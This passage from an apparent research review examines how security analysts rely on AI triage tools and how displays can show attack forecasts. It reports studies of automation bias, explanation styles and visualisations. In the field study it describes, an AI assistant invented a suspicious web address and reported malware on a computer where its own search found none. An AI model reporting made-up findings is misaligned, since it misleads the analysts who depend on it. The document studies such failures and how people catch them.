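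*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) reports a similar pattern among people who sorted simulated security alerts with an AI tool that was sometimes wrong. Participants who received a run of correct recommendations early often began accepting the tool's advice almost automatically. Those who received a misleading one early kept overriding the tool even after its advice improved. The paper gives few figures, and not all the participants were professional analysts. Everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so the researchers did not assign early errors at random. The participants who became sceptical may have been more careful to begin with.

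A more accurate tool can leave fewer errors even when its output is checked less well. If a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases and the reviewer misses 90 per cent of its errors, 4.5 errors remain, compared with 14 in the earlier example. But the reviewer then catches only one error in every 200 cases, so a commander who relies on her as a safeguard gets little protection for the time she spends.

The strongest evidence about working analysts comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) asked 167 professional security analysts to each judge 25 emails that staff had reported as suspicious. One group saw the verdicts and reasons of Microsoft's AI agent, and another worked without it. A third group saw the emails in the agent's order but did not know about the agent. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so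 Bono planted one wrong verdict of each kind in every queue.

| Agent's verdict | Result | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not malicious", wrongly | Analyst missed the malicious email | 46% | 17% |
| "Malicious", wrongly | Analyst condemned a harmless email | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", rightly | Analyst cleared the email | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", rightly | Analyst condemned the email | 88% | 82% |

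Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed far more of the malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared than the comparison group did. The difference between the groups on harmless emails that the agent had wrongly flagged as malicious could easily be chance. Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts, but each person saw only one wrongly flagged email, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. Some of the difference on wrongly cleared emails may come from the order in which analysts saw the emails. The group with the agent saw the emails it had flagged as malicious first, while the comparison group saw the emails in random order.

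Analysts had reason to follow the agent's all-clears, because Bono had told them that about 95 per cent were correct, as they were in the test. Among the 20 emails that the agent cleared in each queue, its users flagged about four fewer harmless ones as malicious and missed about 0.3 more malicious ones. That trade-off is worthwhile if a missed attack does four times as much harm as a needless investigation, the weighting Bono used for the analysts' pay, but not if it does 50 times as much, as in the earlier example.

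Microsoft's product automatically closes the emails that the agent clears, so no analyst sees them. Bono argues that the trial supports this, because analysts mostly agree with the agent anyway. But analysts caught about half of the emails that the agent wrongly cleared, and they would catch none if the product closed those emails automatically.

Other research suggests that experiments can exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the answer, and the effect was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. But Bono's participants were professionals doing a familiar task for performance-related pay, and the effect on wrong all-clears was still large.

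The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

### An AI companion in a working security centre

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, September 2026) is a field study of what happens when designers make checking easy. It covers 14 months in the security centre of a large American university, where most of the analysts are students. Two doctoral researchers worked normal shifts there as entry-level analysts. They noticed that analysts spent much of their time copying details from one system into another, and very little deciding whether an alert was a real intrusion.

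The researchers therefore built an assistant, the Companion, to collect the evidence and leave the decision to the analyst. It is a language model that repeatedly works out what information is missing and calls a tool to get it. It reads an alert's ticket (the record that staff open for each case), searches the centre's logs, looks up outside addresses in threat databases and identifies the device and its owner. It then drafts a report in the centre's usual format. The model ran on a machine inside the centre, so sensitive data stayed there. Its tools could read the centre's systems but not change them.

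During the last four months, six experienced analysts were free to use the Companion or not. Banstola and colleagues studied 108 of their tickets, 100 of them from three analysts. In the first four weeks, the analysts used the Companion on only three tickets. The early reports gave the results of each lookup as text, and the analysts did not accept these results even when they were accurate. One analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand.

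The researchers then added software that opens the web page behind each lookup and takes a screenshot. The language model could write only text, so it could not have invented the picture. Analysts could now see at a glance what a threat database had returned and attach the image to the final report, as they already did with their own screenshots. Use of the Companion rose to 48 per cent of the centre's tickets in the last four weeks. The analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 95 of the 105 tickets that had them. They were also getting used to the tool and writing their own instructions for it, so the screenshots probably do not explain the whole increase.

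The analysts accepted the Companion's evidence more readily than its judgement. They reused some or all of its text in 98 of the 108 tickets but agreed with its verdict in only 72, and they deleted its recommended action in 34. Much of the disagreement came from the analysts' local knowledge. The Companion was uncertain about 40 alerts, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet, which looks suspicious on its own but is ordinary among students who run their own devices.

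The analysts also caught real mistakes. In one draft, the Companion named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any lookup. The address fitted the pattern described in the alert, so the analyst discovered that it was invented only by asking where it had come from. In another case, an alert's background notes linked to a known password-stealing program. The Companion reported the program as if it were on the computer, although its own search had found no sign of it there. It had also looked the program up in a threat database, and a screenshot of that page would have been genuine. Analysts therefore have to check whether a result applies to the machine in question, as well as whether the lookup took place.

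Nobody independently re-examined the tickets, so the number of errors the analysts missed is unknown. The analysts had read the Companion's reasoning before they decided, so their final verdicts cannot serve as the correct answers. They caught one invented address, but the drafts may have contained others. The analysts reused the Companion's text in 91 per cent of reports, which could therefore reflect good judgement or over-reliance.

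Almost all of the analysts' changes made the reports less alarming. In all seven cases of outright disagreement, the Companion had labelled the alert malicious and the analyst labelled it harmless. Analysts made the Companion's verdict more severe on only two tickets, and on 26 they deleted its note that the verdict was uncertain. Most alerts at the university are harmless, so these changes were probably right nearly every time. But a missed attack would be hardest to find later among these tickets, because the filed reports no longer mention the doubt.

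The study is also limited by the Companion's unofficial status. University managers had not approved it for processing tickets, so analysts used it at their own risk and were responsible for whatever they filed, which gave them a strong reason to check its output. Banstola and colleagues expect some caution in such conditions and leave open how trust would change if management adopted the system. An analyst whose command has bought, tested and required a tool may feel that the command shares the blame for its mistakes. Managers had also restricted the Companion to experienced analysts so that fewer errors would slip through. By the end of the study, one of the heaviest users said that they no longer worked on tickets without it.

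The three main users estimated that the Companion saved them roughly a third to a half of their time, though nobody had timed their work without it. For a military centre, the most useful finding is probably that analysts used evidence they could check in seconds but distrusted the same evidence when it was presented as text. This doesn't show whether they would stay alert after a year with an official tool. The Companion also reported only on past alerts and made no forecasts.

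### Explanations for planners and commanders

An explanation adds the reasoning that connects evidence, such as a screenshot, to a conclusion. Military staff need explanations partly because they have to justify forecasts to others. Wang and colleagues describe software for cyber protection teams that grew out of a requirements study from around 2020, based on more than 20 interviews with team members and other cyber staff. The interviewees said that huge stores of incident data lay unused because nobody had time to analyse them. Planners could use an AI's analysis of the data only if they could defend its assumptions when briefing a commander.

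The researchers worked out what the software should show at each stage. A planner would see which data it had used or left out, how it had judged the current state of the network, what it expected to happen next and why, and where it was uncertain. In earlier experiments on simulated perimeter defence, infantry support and convoy routing, the same approach had improved people's performance and reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

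Ten experts then reviewed mock-up screens in three sessions and repeatedly asked for ways to correct the software. Network maps were often out of date, and some events that looked hostile happened harmlessly every time a system started. A planner who can correct the map and watch the forecast change learns more than one who only reads an explanation. The researchers collected opinions about the mock-ups but did not test decisions. They also could not specify in detail what planners would need to make their own projections, because the screens showed the AI's forecast at the start.

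Wang and colleagues then built software that forecasts an intruder's next step. Once it has matched the intruder to a known attacker group, it takes the intruder's two most recent techniques and counts what that group most often did after them in a set of simulated incidents. A planner could check that count in the records. But if the software has identified the wrong group, the forecast may be wrong even though the count is accurate.

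The team may also have lost some accuracy by choosing a method that people could follow. The method behind the explanations identified the right group in 93 per cent of test incidents, compared with 98 per cent for another method the team tried.

In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) ran a controlled comparison of four explanation styles for civilian security work, with 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each participant judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each style, and received an AI recommendation for every alert. The first style showed the AI's confidence as a bar. The second gave two or three sentences of reasoning. The third, counterfactual style told people what would have changed the recommendation, for instance that the alert would have had a lower priority if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats.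 The fourth, a hybrid, showed the confidence bar and let people open the written reasons.

| Style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust (0–100) | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

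Rajhans does not report effect sizes, but they can be calculated from the published test statistics. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that a factor explains once differences between participants are set aside. For accuracy, the statistic of 18.42, with 3 and 69 degrees of freedom, gives (3 × 18.42) ÷ (3 × 18.42 + 69), or 0.44. The same calculation gives 0.50 for workload and 0.38 for trust. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.14 large. Together, the participants judged about 79 of 96 alerts correctly with the hybrid style and 62 with the confidence bar, a difference of less than one alert per person.

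The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show that any explanation style is better than a recommendation alone. It also cannot show whether people relied on the AI appropriately, because Rajhans does not say how often the recommendations were wrong or how many of the changed answers became correct. The "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire in which a higher number means more trust, which is good only if the tool is reliable.

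Half of the participants were students, and Rajhans calls the sample small and the design guidelines preliminary. One guideline is hard to reconcile with the results because it recommends written reasons as the main explanation for junior analysts, and novices were the group that tended to accept written reasons uncritically.

### When explanations help and when they mislead

Explanations can help because they give people something to check. An analyst who reads that a forecast depends on a stolen password can find out whether the password still works. Without the reason, she can only accept or reject the forecast. A commander also needs to know the reasons for a forecast in order to weigh it against facts the tool lacks, such as a convoy leaving at dawn.

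Explanations can also make a wrong claim more persuasive. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. An analyst who needs ten minutes to investigate an alert herself will probably check the explanation if that takes two minutes, but if it takes nine, she may accept it because it reads well. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, report the same concern in medicine, where detailed explanations can overload busy doctors and push them towards shortcuts. Their paper also covers defence but collects no new data.

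In Bono's trial, each wrong "not malicious" verdict came with a generic justification that was persuasive but uninformative. It fitted the email and contradicted nothing obvious in it. The agent's explanations for harmless emails were typically that it had found no evidence of phishing. An analyst can check a "malicious" verdict by opening a suspicious link, but has no single place to check that evidence is absent. This may help explain why the agent's wrong "not malicious" verdicts misled analysts more than its wrong "malicious" ones did.

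For the convoy server, a checkable explanation would be that the stolen password opens an account on that server and that somebody used the laptop to look up the server's address at 2.14. The sergeant can test both statements in a few minutes, and either could be false. A merely plausible explanation would be that the activity is consistent with an adversary who wants to disrupt logistics. This sounds expert, but nothing in the logs could disprove it. A useful test of any explanation is therefore whether a network record could prove it wrong.

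Even an explanation the sergeant can check covers only what is happening now. The password and the lookup can both be real while the 70 per cent is badly wrong, so the sergeant needs the tool's past record to judge that figure. A written explanation may also have little to do with how the tool reached its number. If one program calculates the probability and a language model then writes the reasons, those reasons may be true without being the ones that produced the forecast.

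Analysts often cannot explain their own correct decisions. Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security centre six cases built from the centre's own alarms and asked for a decision and a reason. The analysts judged 83 per cent of the alarms correctly, but only 39 per cent of their explanations identified the real cause. Neither experience nor self-confidence predicted who would explain well. Commanders should therefore be careful with fluent explanations from human analysts as well as from software. Software could supply better reasons, but an analyst who did not understand the alarm might simply repeat them.

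People may also ignore explanations. In a pilot at a working network-defence operation, analysts made little use of software that explained why an AI had flagged a file as malicious, and their accuracy did not improve. *Too Much to Trust?* (2025) surveyed 248 people and interviewed 24 to learn which explanations security analysts consider trustworthy and useful. These preferences can help designers make explanations that analysts will open, but an analyst's confidence in an explanation is not evidence that it improved their decision.

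Another approach is to delay or withhold the tool's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on wrong advice when they must commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. The sergeant could write down which machine she expects the intruder to try next before seeing the tool's list. This might take one of her forty minutes. The centre would also have a record of how often she changed her mind, and in which direction.

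*ContextBuddy* (2025) describes software that suggests which evidence an analyst should look at next. In a test with 13 non-experts, they performed better with it. But in computer simulations, analysts who accepted its suggestions whenever this made their prediction more confident sometimes did worse than they would have alone.

### Military analysts and real forecasts

Very little of this evidence comes from military network defenders. In *A human-in-the-loop approach to understanding situation awareness in cyber defence analysis*, Tyworth, Giacobe and colleagues (2013) criticised researchers for building cyber defence tools while treating the operator as an abstraction. Their own work included 14 interviews with military personnel. In 2026, Moosmann and colleagues searched for studies that asked security-centre staff to explain their decisions on alarms. They found 55 papers with user studies,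 of which only 14 clearly limited their participants to security-centre professionals. Only one, with four analysts, came close to addressing their question.

One experiment in that search involved 30 professional analysts from the US Army Research Laboratory, who sorted alarms from a simulated attack but were not asked to explain their decisions. Kahn and colleagues studied officer cadets, but the task was identifying aircraft. The research on cyber protection teams has consulted military experts about designs but has not yet measured their decisions.

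None of these experiments asked people to accept or reject a prediction of what an intruder would do next. Bono's analysts judged emails that had already arrived, while the university's analysts and Moosmann's and Rajhans's participants judged alerts. The results probably apply in part to forecasts, since a long run of correct outputs should make people less attentive whether the outputs concern the past or the future. Forecasts should be harder to check, though, because the predicted event cannot yet appear in any log.

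Measures of over-reliance and under-reliance work poorly for forecasts because both require somebody to know whether the tool was right. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that such measures suit problems in which people know the options and can eventually learn the answer. They think the measures mislead in open-ended situations, where goals and outcomes are partly unknowable and the hard part is working out what to decide. A commander facing an intruder is often in that position, and may do better to ask how the convoy could leave without the server than whether to believe the 70 per cent forecast.

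Benk and Sokol's objection is weaker for narrow forecasts with a deadline, such as whether an intruder will log in to a named server within 40 minutes. Researchers can score these forecasts if nobody intervenes. But a single outcome does not show whether the analyst was right to accept the forecast, because even a calibrated tool's forecasts sometimes fail. She over-relies if she treats a 70 per cent forecast as certain, or if she accepts the figure when evidence available to her, such as a scheduled security test, should have lowered it. To measure over-reliance, researchers would have to compare her decisions over many forecasts with the probability that the available evidence justified each time.

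## Which displays help operators follow a predicted attack?

An analyst can weigh a forecast against the evidence only if her screen shows both. Forecasts are awkward to draw because the display has to put predicted events beside ones that have happened without making the two look alike. It also has to serve people with different jobs. The sergeant needs to find the convoy server among hundreds of machines, trace the predicted route back to the stolen password and see how much of the forty minutes is left. The planner needs to compare several routes, including unlikely ones, and the commander needs to see the convoy as well as the server.

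### What planners asked for

*Enhancing Operational Planning and Situational Awareness for Cyberspace Operations* (Arik, Venables and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 requirements for a planning display, drawn from a review of 37 papers and interviews with six staff of the 2021 Crossed Swords exercise. In that exercise, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn trains teams that attack networks. Twenty-two people on the centre's planning course then rated the requirements in an online survey, and a requirement passed if at least 70 per cent agreed with it.

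The interviewees wanted layers, filters for friendly and hostile units, a geographical map and a timeline. They also wanted a machine's details to appear when the pointer rests on it, automatic reports, and symbols that every level of command would understand. The published summaries of the interviews don't mention forecasts; the call for predictive analysis came from the literature review.

Four of the 30 requirements fell short of the survey's threshold, although the paper's conclusion counts all 30 as validated. One of the four was real-time information management, which the sergeant needs, though a planner with several days may not. The threshold was 16 of the 22 respondents, so one or two answers could decide whether a requirement passed.

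The exercise staff used to draw their plans in open-source drawing software. By 2022 they had an unfinished tool, Cyber Planner, which shows both sides' units and the links between machines, and groups the opposing team's units as targets. Arik and colleagues judged that it demonstrated the value of filters and visible links, but they did not time the planners or score their plans. The tool also suits attackers better than defenders, who have to work out which of their own machines the enemy has chosen as targets.

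### How many published displays cover the future

*Systematic Literature Review on Cyber Situational Awareness Visualizations* (Jiang, Jayatilaka and colleagues, 2022) covers 54 papers, found in a February 2021 search, that presented a display with a design or a working version. Of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, 50 papers supported perception, 29 comprehension and only ten projection, and a paper could count at more than one level. Thirty papers displayed threat information, but only nine displayed the impact of an attack and only ten displayed plans for responding. The displays that supported projection were most often network diagrams and similar forms, and none was a geographical map or an ordinary chart.

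The reviewers also graded the evidence for each display. Matching their two lists shows how much testing the ten projection displays had received.

| Best evidence for the display | All 54 papers | The ten that support projection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 |
| Demonstration or toy example | 28 | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 8 | 1 |
| Academic study | 3 | 1 |
| Industrial case study | 6 | 1 |
| Use in practice | 4 | 1 |

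Even the stronger entries have limited evidence behind them. The expert opinions came from 104 specialists, 12 of them users of the system, who filled in a questionnaire after a three-hour live demonstration. For the display in practical use, the designers mention customer feedback but give no details. "Supports projection" is the reviewers' judgement of a design, so it doesn't show that any user predicted an attack better with that design.

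The display with the best field evidence in the review shows past activity. Analysts at a security centre serving 5,000 users worked with it every day, and its designers observed them over six months and collected their comments by email for a year. When an analyst opens an event, the display shows the network traffic around it, so she can see whether the event breaks a pattern. It does not show what may happen next.

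### Network maps

The most familiar network display draws each machine as a point, or node, and each connection as a line. A prediction usually appears as a highlighted line or arrow from the compromised laptop to the convoy server. The sergeant can see at once which machines lie between the two and where an operator could cut the route.

This kind of drawing quickly becomes cluttered when it shows a real network. *A 3D mixed reality visualization of network topology and activity* (Ask, Kullman and colleagues, 2023) used data from NATO's Locked Shields exercise, and its display could show up to 958 nodes and groups at once, joined by up to 789 lines. Clutter was among the most common complaints Jiang and colleagues found, appearing in 17 of the 54 papers.

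Designers let users reduce clutter by filtering the map, zooming in, or collapsing a group of machines into one symbol, but all three can hide a predicted attack. If the sergeant filters the map to machines with alerts, the convoy server disappears because nothing has happened to it yet. If the map collapses the supply base into one symbol, the laptop and the server become the same point and the arrow between them disappears. A map for following predictions therefore has to exempt the predicted target and the next few candidates from any filter the user applies.

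Operators can also be misled, less obviously, by where machines appear on a network map. On most maps, drawing software positions the machines, mainly to keep lines from crossing. Machines shown side by side may therefore have a firewall between them, while machines at opposite edges may share a password. An operator who protects the machines shown closest to the server may be protecting the wrong ones.

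### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows the prediction as a path with a likelihood attached. This suits the planner, who can see which single step to block to close the most routes. It works only if readers understand the notation, which has no standard form. In *A Review of Attack Graph and Attack Tree Visual Syntax*, Lallie, Debattista and Bal (2019) examined more than 180 published attack graphs and attack trees (a related form that branches out from the attacker's goal). They found more than 75 ways of drawing the graphs and more than 20 of drawing the trees.

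The most serious omission they found is that when two conditions lead to one step, many graphs do not show whether the attacker needs both or only one. Suppose that two lines lead to the convoy server, one from a stolen password, with probability 0.6, and one from access to the administrators' network, with probability 0.5, and that the two are independent. If the intruder needs both, the chance of reaching the server is 0.30, and resetting the password stops the attack. If either is enough, the chance is 0.80, and resetting the password only reduces it to 0.50.

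Experiments give attack graphs some support. Lallie and colleagues compared them with fault trees, diagrams engineers use to show how small failures combine into a large one. *Improving Attack Graph Visual Syntax Configurations* (Sherzhanov, Atlam and colleagues, 2024) reports that people understood attacks better with the graphs. It also summarises *An empirical evaluation of the effectiveness of attack graphs and MITRE ATT&CK* (Pirca and Lallie, 2023), which compared the graphs with the ATT&CK catalogue's grid of tactics and techniques. The graphs did better on every measure, but the measures were participants' stated preference and confidence, which are weaker evidence than a test of understanding.

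Sherzhanov and colleagues then tried to improve the graph. They coloured conditions orange and exploits reddish purple, drew the attacker's goal as a vermilion octagon, and joined the lines wherever an attacker needs several conditions at once. In an online test, 83 people answered questions about three attacks, using either this design or a plainer one. People using the new design scored 0.06 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

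With the new design, the 46 non-experts scored 0.12 higher and the 37 experts scored 0.05 lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Scores fell by about 0.34 between the first attack and the second and recovered on the third, so the attack and its questions affected scores far more than the design did. The study counted anyone with a computer science degree or five years in the computer industry as an expert, so the results may have little bearing on trained military analysts.

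Colour alone is also a poor way to mark a predicted step. Sherzhanov and colleagues note that about one man in 12 has a colour vision deficiency. On a shift of 12 men, the chance that at least one has it is about 65 per cent.

Preferences are an uncertain guide to design. In *Evaluating practitioner cyber-security attack graph configuration preferences* (2018), 212 lecturers, students and practitioners scored different layouts and favoured a flow from top to bottom, with conditions drawn as ellipses. Both designs in the 2024 test drew conditions as rectangles, and nobody has shown that the difference affects understanding. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025) concerns whether people accept trees that also show the defender's countermeasures, but a commander may accept a diagram and still misread it.

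A fair comparison of displays has to keep the attack constant and change only the drawing. In *From Attack Trees to Attack Graphs*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Gerritse (2026) describes software that converts an attack-defence tree into an attack graph of the same attack. Her 36 participants worked with both forms in a balanced order. The same method could compare two drawings of one forecast.

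### Timelines

A timeline is the only common display that directly shows how much time the operator has left. Past events lie to the left of a line marking the present, and the predicted event lies to the right. The sergeant can see that the login came before the password theft and that 25 of the 40 minutes have passed.

A single mark on the right of the timeline suggests that the tool can predict exactly when the intruder will move. A shaded band is better for a forecast of entry within forty minutes. If the forecast runs from a password theft at 1.52 but the countdown starts with the alert at 2.04, the operator sees 12 minutes too many. The screen needs to show both times, and the tool's developers have to state which one starts the clock.

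Timelines work well alongside other displays. Leal Díaz, Pastrana and Nadeem (2023) built a dashboard that combines a graph of attackers' strategies, a timeline of their actions and a grid of attack stages that highlights the most critical alerts. An analyst can move from a suspicious path in the graph to the order and timing of the steps. Machine-learning software builds the graph from past intrusion alerts, so the graph could suggest an intruder's likely next steps only if the intruder repeats an earlier attack.

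Some displays show the order of events but not their timing. One of the ten projection displays in the review divides an attack into five phases so that a commander can see which comes next. This is easier to explain than a network map, but a commander could wrongly assume that the next phase will begin within minutes.

The way risk is marked on a diagram can affect how quickly people read it. In *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models*, Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019) compared graphical marks with text for showing risk on sequence diagrams, which show the messages between parts of a system in order from top to bottom. The two groups understood the diagrams equally well, but the group with graphical marks spent 23 per cent less time on each task. It is uncertain whether the same reduction would apply to a ten-minute review, but if it did, the sergeant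 would have about two more minutes.

NATO also set up a research group, IST-141, on visual analytics, which combines automatic analysis with interactive displays so that people can look for patterns they had not specified in advance. This is more useful to a tier-two centre comparing intrusions at several bases than to a sergeant with one warning and little time.

### Maps of mission dependence

A useful display for commanders shows which missions depend on which machines, such as a convoy that relies on a particular server. One design in the review does this in layers, with types of mission at the top, the tasks each mission needs below them, and the machines that support each task at the bottom. When an attack on a machine is predicted, the display can then show a warning for the missions that depend on it.

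Another design shows how the risk to a device affects the business process it supports. It draws the process as a solid area, with a hole for each compromised device in proportion to a score for the device's operational impact. A manager who knows nothing about networks can see that a process is impaired. Jiang and colleagues found no evaluation of this design.

Backups are hard to draw this way. Suppose the convoy server and its backup can each do the whole job. Losing one does no immediate harm, but losing both stops the convoy. If the display gives each machine half the area, losing one would make the process look half lost while it is still working normally, and the commander might order a disruptive response to protect it.

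*A comparative analysis of visualisation techniques to achieve cyber situational awareness* (Llopis, Hingant and colleagues, 2018) describes CyCOP, a Spanish tool developed by the Polytechnic University of Valencia and the defence ministry. It combines data on military units with data from security sensors, and links each machine to its unit and operation. A gauge shows the threat level for the whole system. Users can also choose a set of machines and a set of incidents, and the tool calculates what the threat level would become. The result shows how severe an attack on a convoy server, for example, would be, but not how likely it is, so a commander would be wrong to read it as a forecast.

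Mission maps also go out of date in ways that network sensors can't detect. Llopis and colleagues describe an approach in which a military planner enters the machines each mission uses, and they warn that manual entry produces outdated views. For example, once a convoy's drivers have printed their schedule, losing the server that stores it does much less harm, but the map will still tie the convoy to that server until somebody changes the entry.

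A commander's picture can also leave out too much about the attacker. Ask and colleagues cite research in which local and national Swedish officials described what they needed from a shared picture of a cyber incident, and none listed knowledge of the adversary's behaviour. A display built only from such requests would show the threatened convoy but not the reason to expect an attack, which the commander needs to judge whether the forecast justifies a disconnection.

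### Written answers from language models

Assistants such as the university's Companion deliver much of their output as prose. A forecast might read, "The intruder will probably use the stolen password to enter the convoy server." The sergeant can ask what evidence supports the forecast, and the commander can ask what else depends on the server, without either of them having to learn any notation.

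Omissions are harder to notice in prose, though. Somebody who knows the base may notice that the backup server is missing from a map, but a fluent paragraph that omits it looks complete. An assistant also can't support a forecast with the kind of screenshots that helped the Companion's users, because the event hasn't happened. It could still link each statement about the past to its record on a timeline, and keep the forecast in a separate sentence. The field study of the Companion did not compare it with a map, so it doesn't show which helps analysts more in following an unfolding attack.

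### Military maps and three-dimensional scenes

The Royal Military Academy in Brussels tried to present cyber events in a form that commanders already read. Llopis and colleagues describe the resulting demonstrator, VISA, in an invented scenario where a network links a headquarters in Madrid with units in Ferrol, Rota and Valencia, and an intruder has taken over one workstation. VISA shows that workstation and the intruder's control server on a map, in the style of conventional military symbols. It also shows what the intruder is expected to do next, based on threat intelligence and a model of enemy behaviour: spread to other machines, attack the data centre and tamper with the service that commanders use to direct their forces.

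A commander can brief from this map without a specialist to explain it, but it misleads viewers about how an intruder moves. An arrow from Ferrol to Madrid looks like a journey of hundreds of kilometres, which defenders might spot and intercept on the way. The intruder can make the move in seconds, or be active in both places at once. Llopis and colleagues themselves thought the map supported only perception and comprehension, and the academy had built a three-dimensional view for projection.

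In that view, each service is an object floating in space. Its size shows its importance to the mission, and its colour, from blue to pink, shows the level of threat. Its height depends on three forces. Its importance and the attacker's interest in it pull it up, and its security controls pull it down. Expert rules turn measurements into the strength of each force.

Staff can use the view to compare responses. In the scenario, the first option is to remove the infected workstations, block the addresses their malware reports to and update the sensors. The second adds a rule that only a short list of machines in Madrid may reach the threatened service. The second option brings the service lower and so makes it look safer, but none of the three forces represents the loss of the service to everyone in Madrid whose machine is not on the list.

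Different problems can also produce the same height. If, for simplicity, the forces add up, a convoy server with importance 0.8, attacker interest 0.2 and controls of 0.5 floats at 0.5, and so does a personnel server with importance 0.2, attacker interest 0.8 and the same controls. The intruder is probably heading for the personnel server, but a commander who looks only at height would treat the two alike. Clicking on an object opens a triangle that shows the three forces separately, so a commander who clicks can tell the servers apart. Neither the height nor the triangle shows the probability of an attack or the time left.

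The United States tried more immersive displays. In 2012 DARPA announced Plan X, a programme to let the military plan, carry out and assess cyber operations much as it does physical ones. In 2014 DARPA tested virtual-reality headsets for viewing networks. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office later continued the work as Project IKE and handed it to Cyber Command in 2021.

### A test of mixed reality with cadets

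In one of the few controlled experiments on military users, Ask and colleagues divided 22 cadets from Norway's military cyber academy into pairs. Six pairs wore mixed-reality headsets, which showed the network as cubes and lines in the room around them. Five pairs used a paper diagram and the flat network graph in Arkime, a program for recording and searching network traffic. Both groups saw the same network from the 2022 Locked Shields exercise.

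One cadet in each pair heard a briefing on the network and explained it to the other. Each pair then had 40 minutes to look for the five hostile machines sending the most traffic to the defended network and, if time allowed, for machines on their own side that the attackers had used to move further in. Finally, each cadet answered questions alone but could consult the pair's notes.

| Measure | Headset (12 cadets) | Flat display (10 cadets) |
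|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct diagram of the network | 4 of 12 | 9 of 10 |
| Hostile machines correctly named, out of five | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Targeted parts of the network named, out of five | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Accuracy in describing the activity (0–1) | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy in naming the type of incident (0–1) | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Relevance of the proposed actions (0–1) | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Own machines the attackers had used, correctly named | 1.3 | 0.2 |

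The differences in the last three rows could be due to chance. The headset group did worse on the first measure. Ask and colleagues expected this because the answer options were flat diagrams like the one the other group had studied. The headset did not make its users overconfident in that test. Their average confidence was 42 per cent, against 85 per cent in the other group.

Pairs with headsets also reported that communication was less demanding, and they spent more of their talk checking that they understood each other. One observer scored all the headset pairs and another scored all the flat-display pairs. They compared their scoring on only one pair, so part of the difference in talk could come from the observers.

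The software probably caused much of the large gap in finding hostile machines. The headset showed busy connections as brighter lines. Arkime, the flat display, showed them as thicker lines and gave the exact count only when the user pointed at one. The task was to find the busiest machines. The hostile machines that the headset group correctly named accounted for about 48,600 connections on average, while those named by the flat-display group accounted for 57, so the flat graph evidently failed to make the busiest machines stand out. A better flat graph might have closed much of the gap, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the third dimension from the effect of how the connections were drawn.

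The members of each of the 11 pairs worked from the same notes, but the analysis treated them as 22 independent people, so the evidence is weaker than the published significance levels suggest. The headsets overheated on the first day, and some cadets had to swap them mid-trial until the researchers attached battery packs.

The better picture did not lead to different decisions. Given four possible responses, 20 of the 22 cadets chose to investigate selected machines. The other two, both from the headset group, chose to cut connections. Ask and colleagues suggest that shared training or the small sample may explain the agreement. The question may also have been too easy to reveal a difference, since one option was to attack the suspected machines and another was to cut off the whole network.

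### Measuring awareness of what comes next

The cadets searched recorded traffic for attacks and were not asked what the attackers would do next. Ask and colleagues intended the written report to capture how the situation might evolve, but its three questions covered the activity, the type of incident and the action to take. The experiment therefore measured Endsley's first two levels much better than the third, on which a prediction display depends.

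Llopis and colleagues proposed a more direct way to test their own displays, using staff at military incident-response centres, but had not yet tried it. The method, called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, comes from research on aircraft cockpits. The experimenter stops a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the participant about the situation at that moment, then compares the answers with what was true in the simulation.

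In the invented incident, the experimenter might stop the simulation at 2.20 and question the sergeant. Asking which password the intruder has would test her perception, and asking what the intruder is collecting would test her comprehension. To test projection, the experimenter would ask which machine she expects the intruder to try next, and by when. The method suits a simulator because nobody can blank the screens of a working security centre during an attack.

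If the screen has just shown a 70 per cent chance of an attack on the convoy server, the sergeant can name that server from memory, so a correct answer would show only that she had read the forecast. To test whether a display helps her think ahead, the experimenter has to include cases in which the forecast is wrong and the evidence on the screen shows it, such as a record of the intruder looking up the backup server's address. Comparison with a group that has the same evidence but no forecast would show how much the prediction itself adds. The script must also fix the intruder's next move in advance, because a defender who acts before the simulation stops can change the correct answer.

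## How should the uncertainty of a prediction be shown?

In the earlier example of a base's fuel records, after an alert confirmed the password theft, an attack graph gave a 64 per cent chance that the intruder would reach the server. The operator also wants to know when the intruder might arrive and which other machines are at risk. She needs some idea of how reliable the model is in this situation, for instance whether anyone has updated its map since a new firewall went in.

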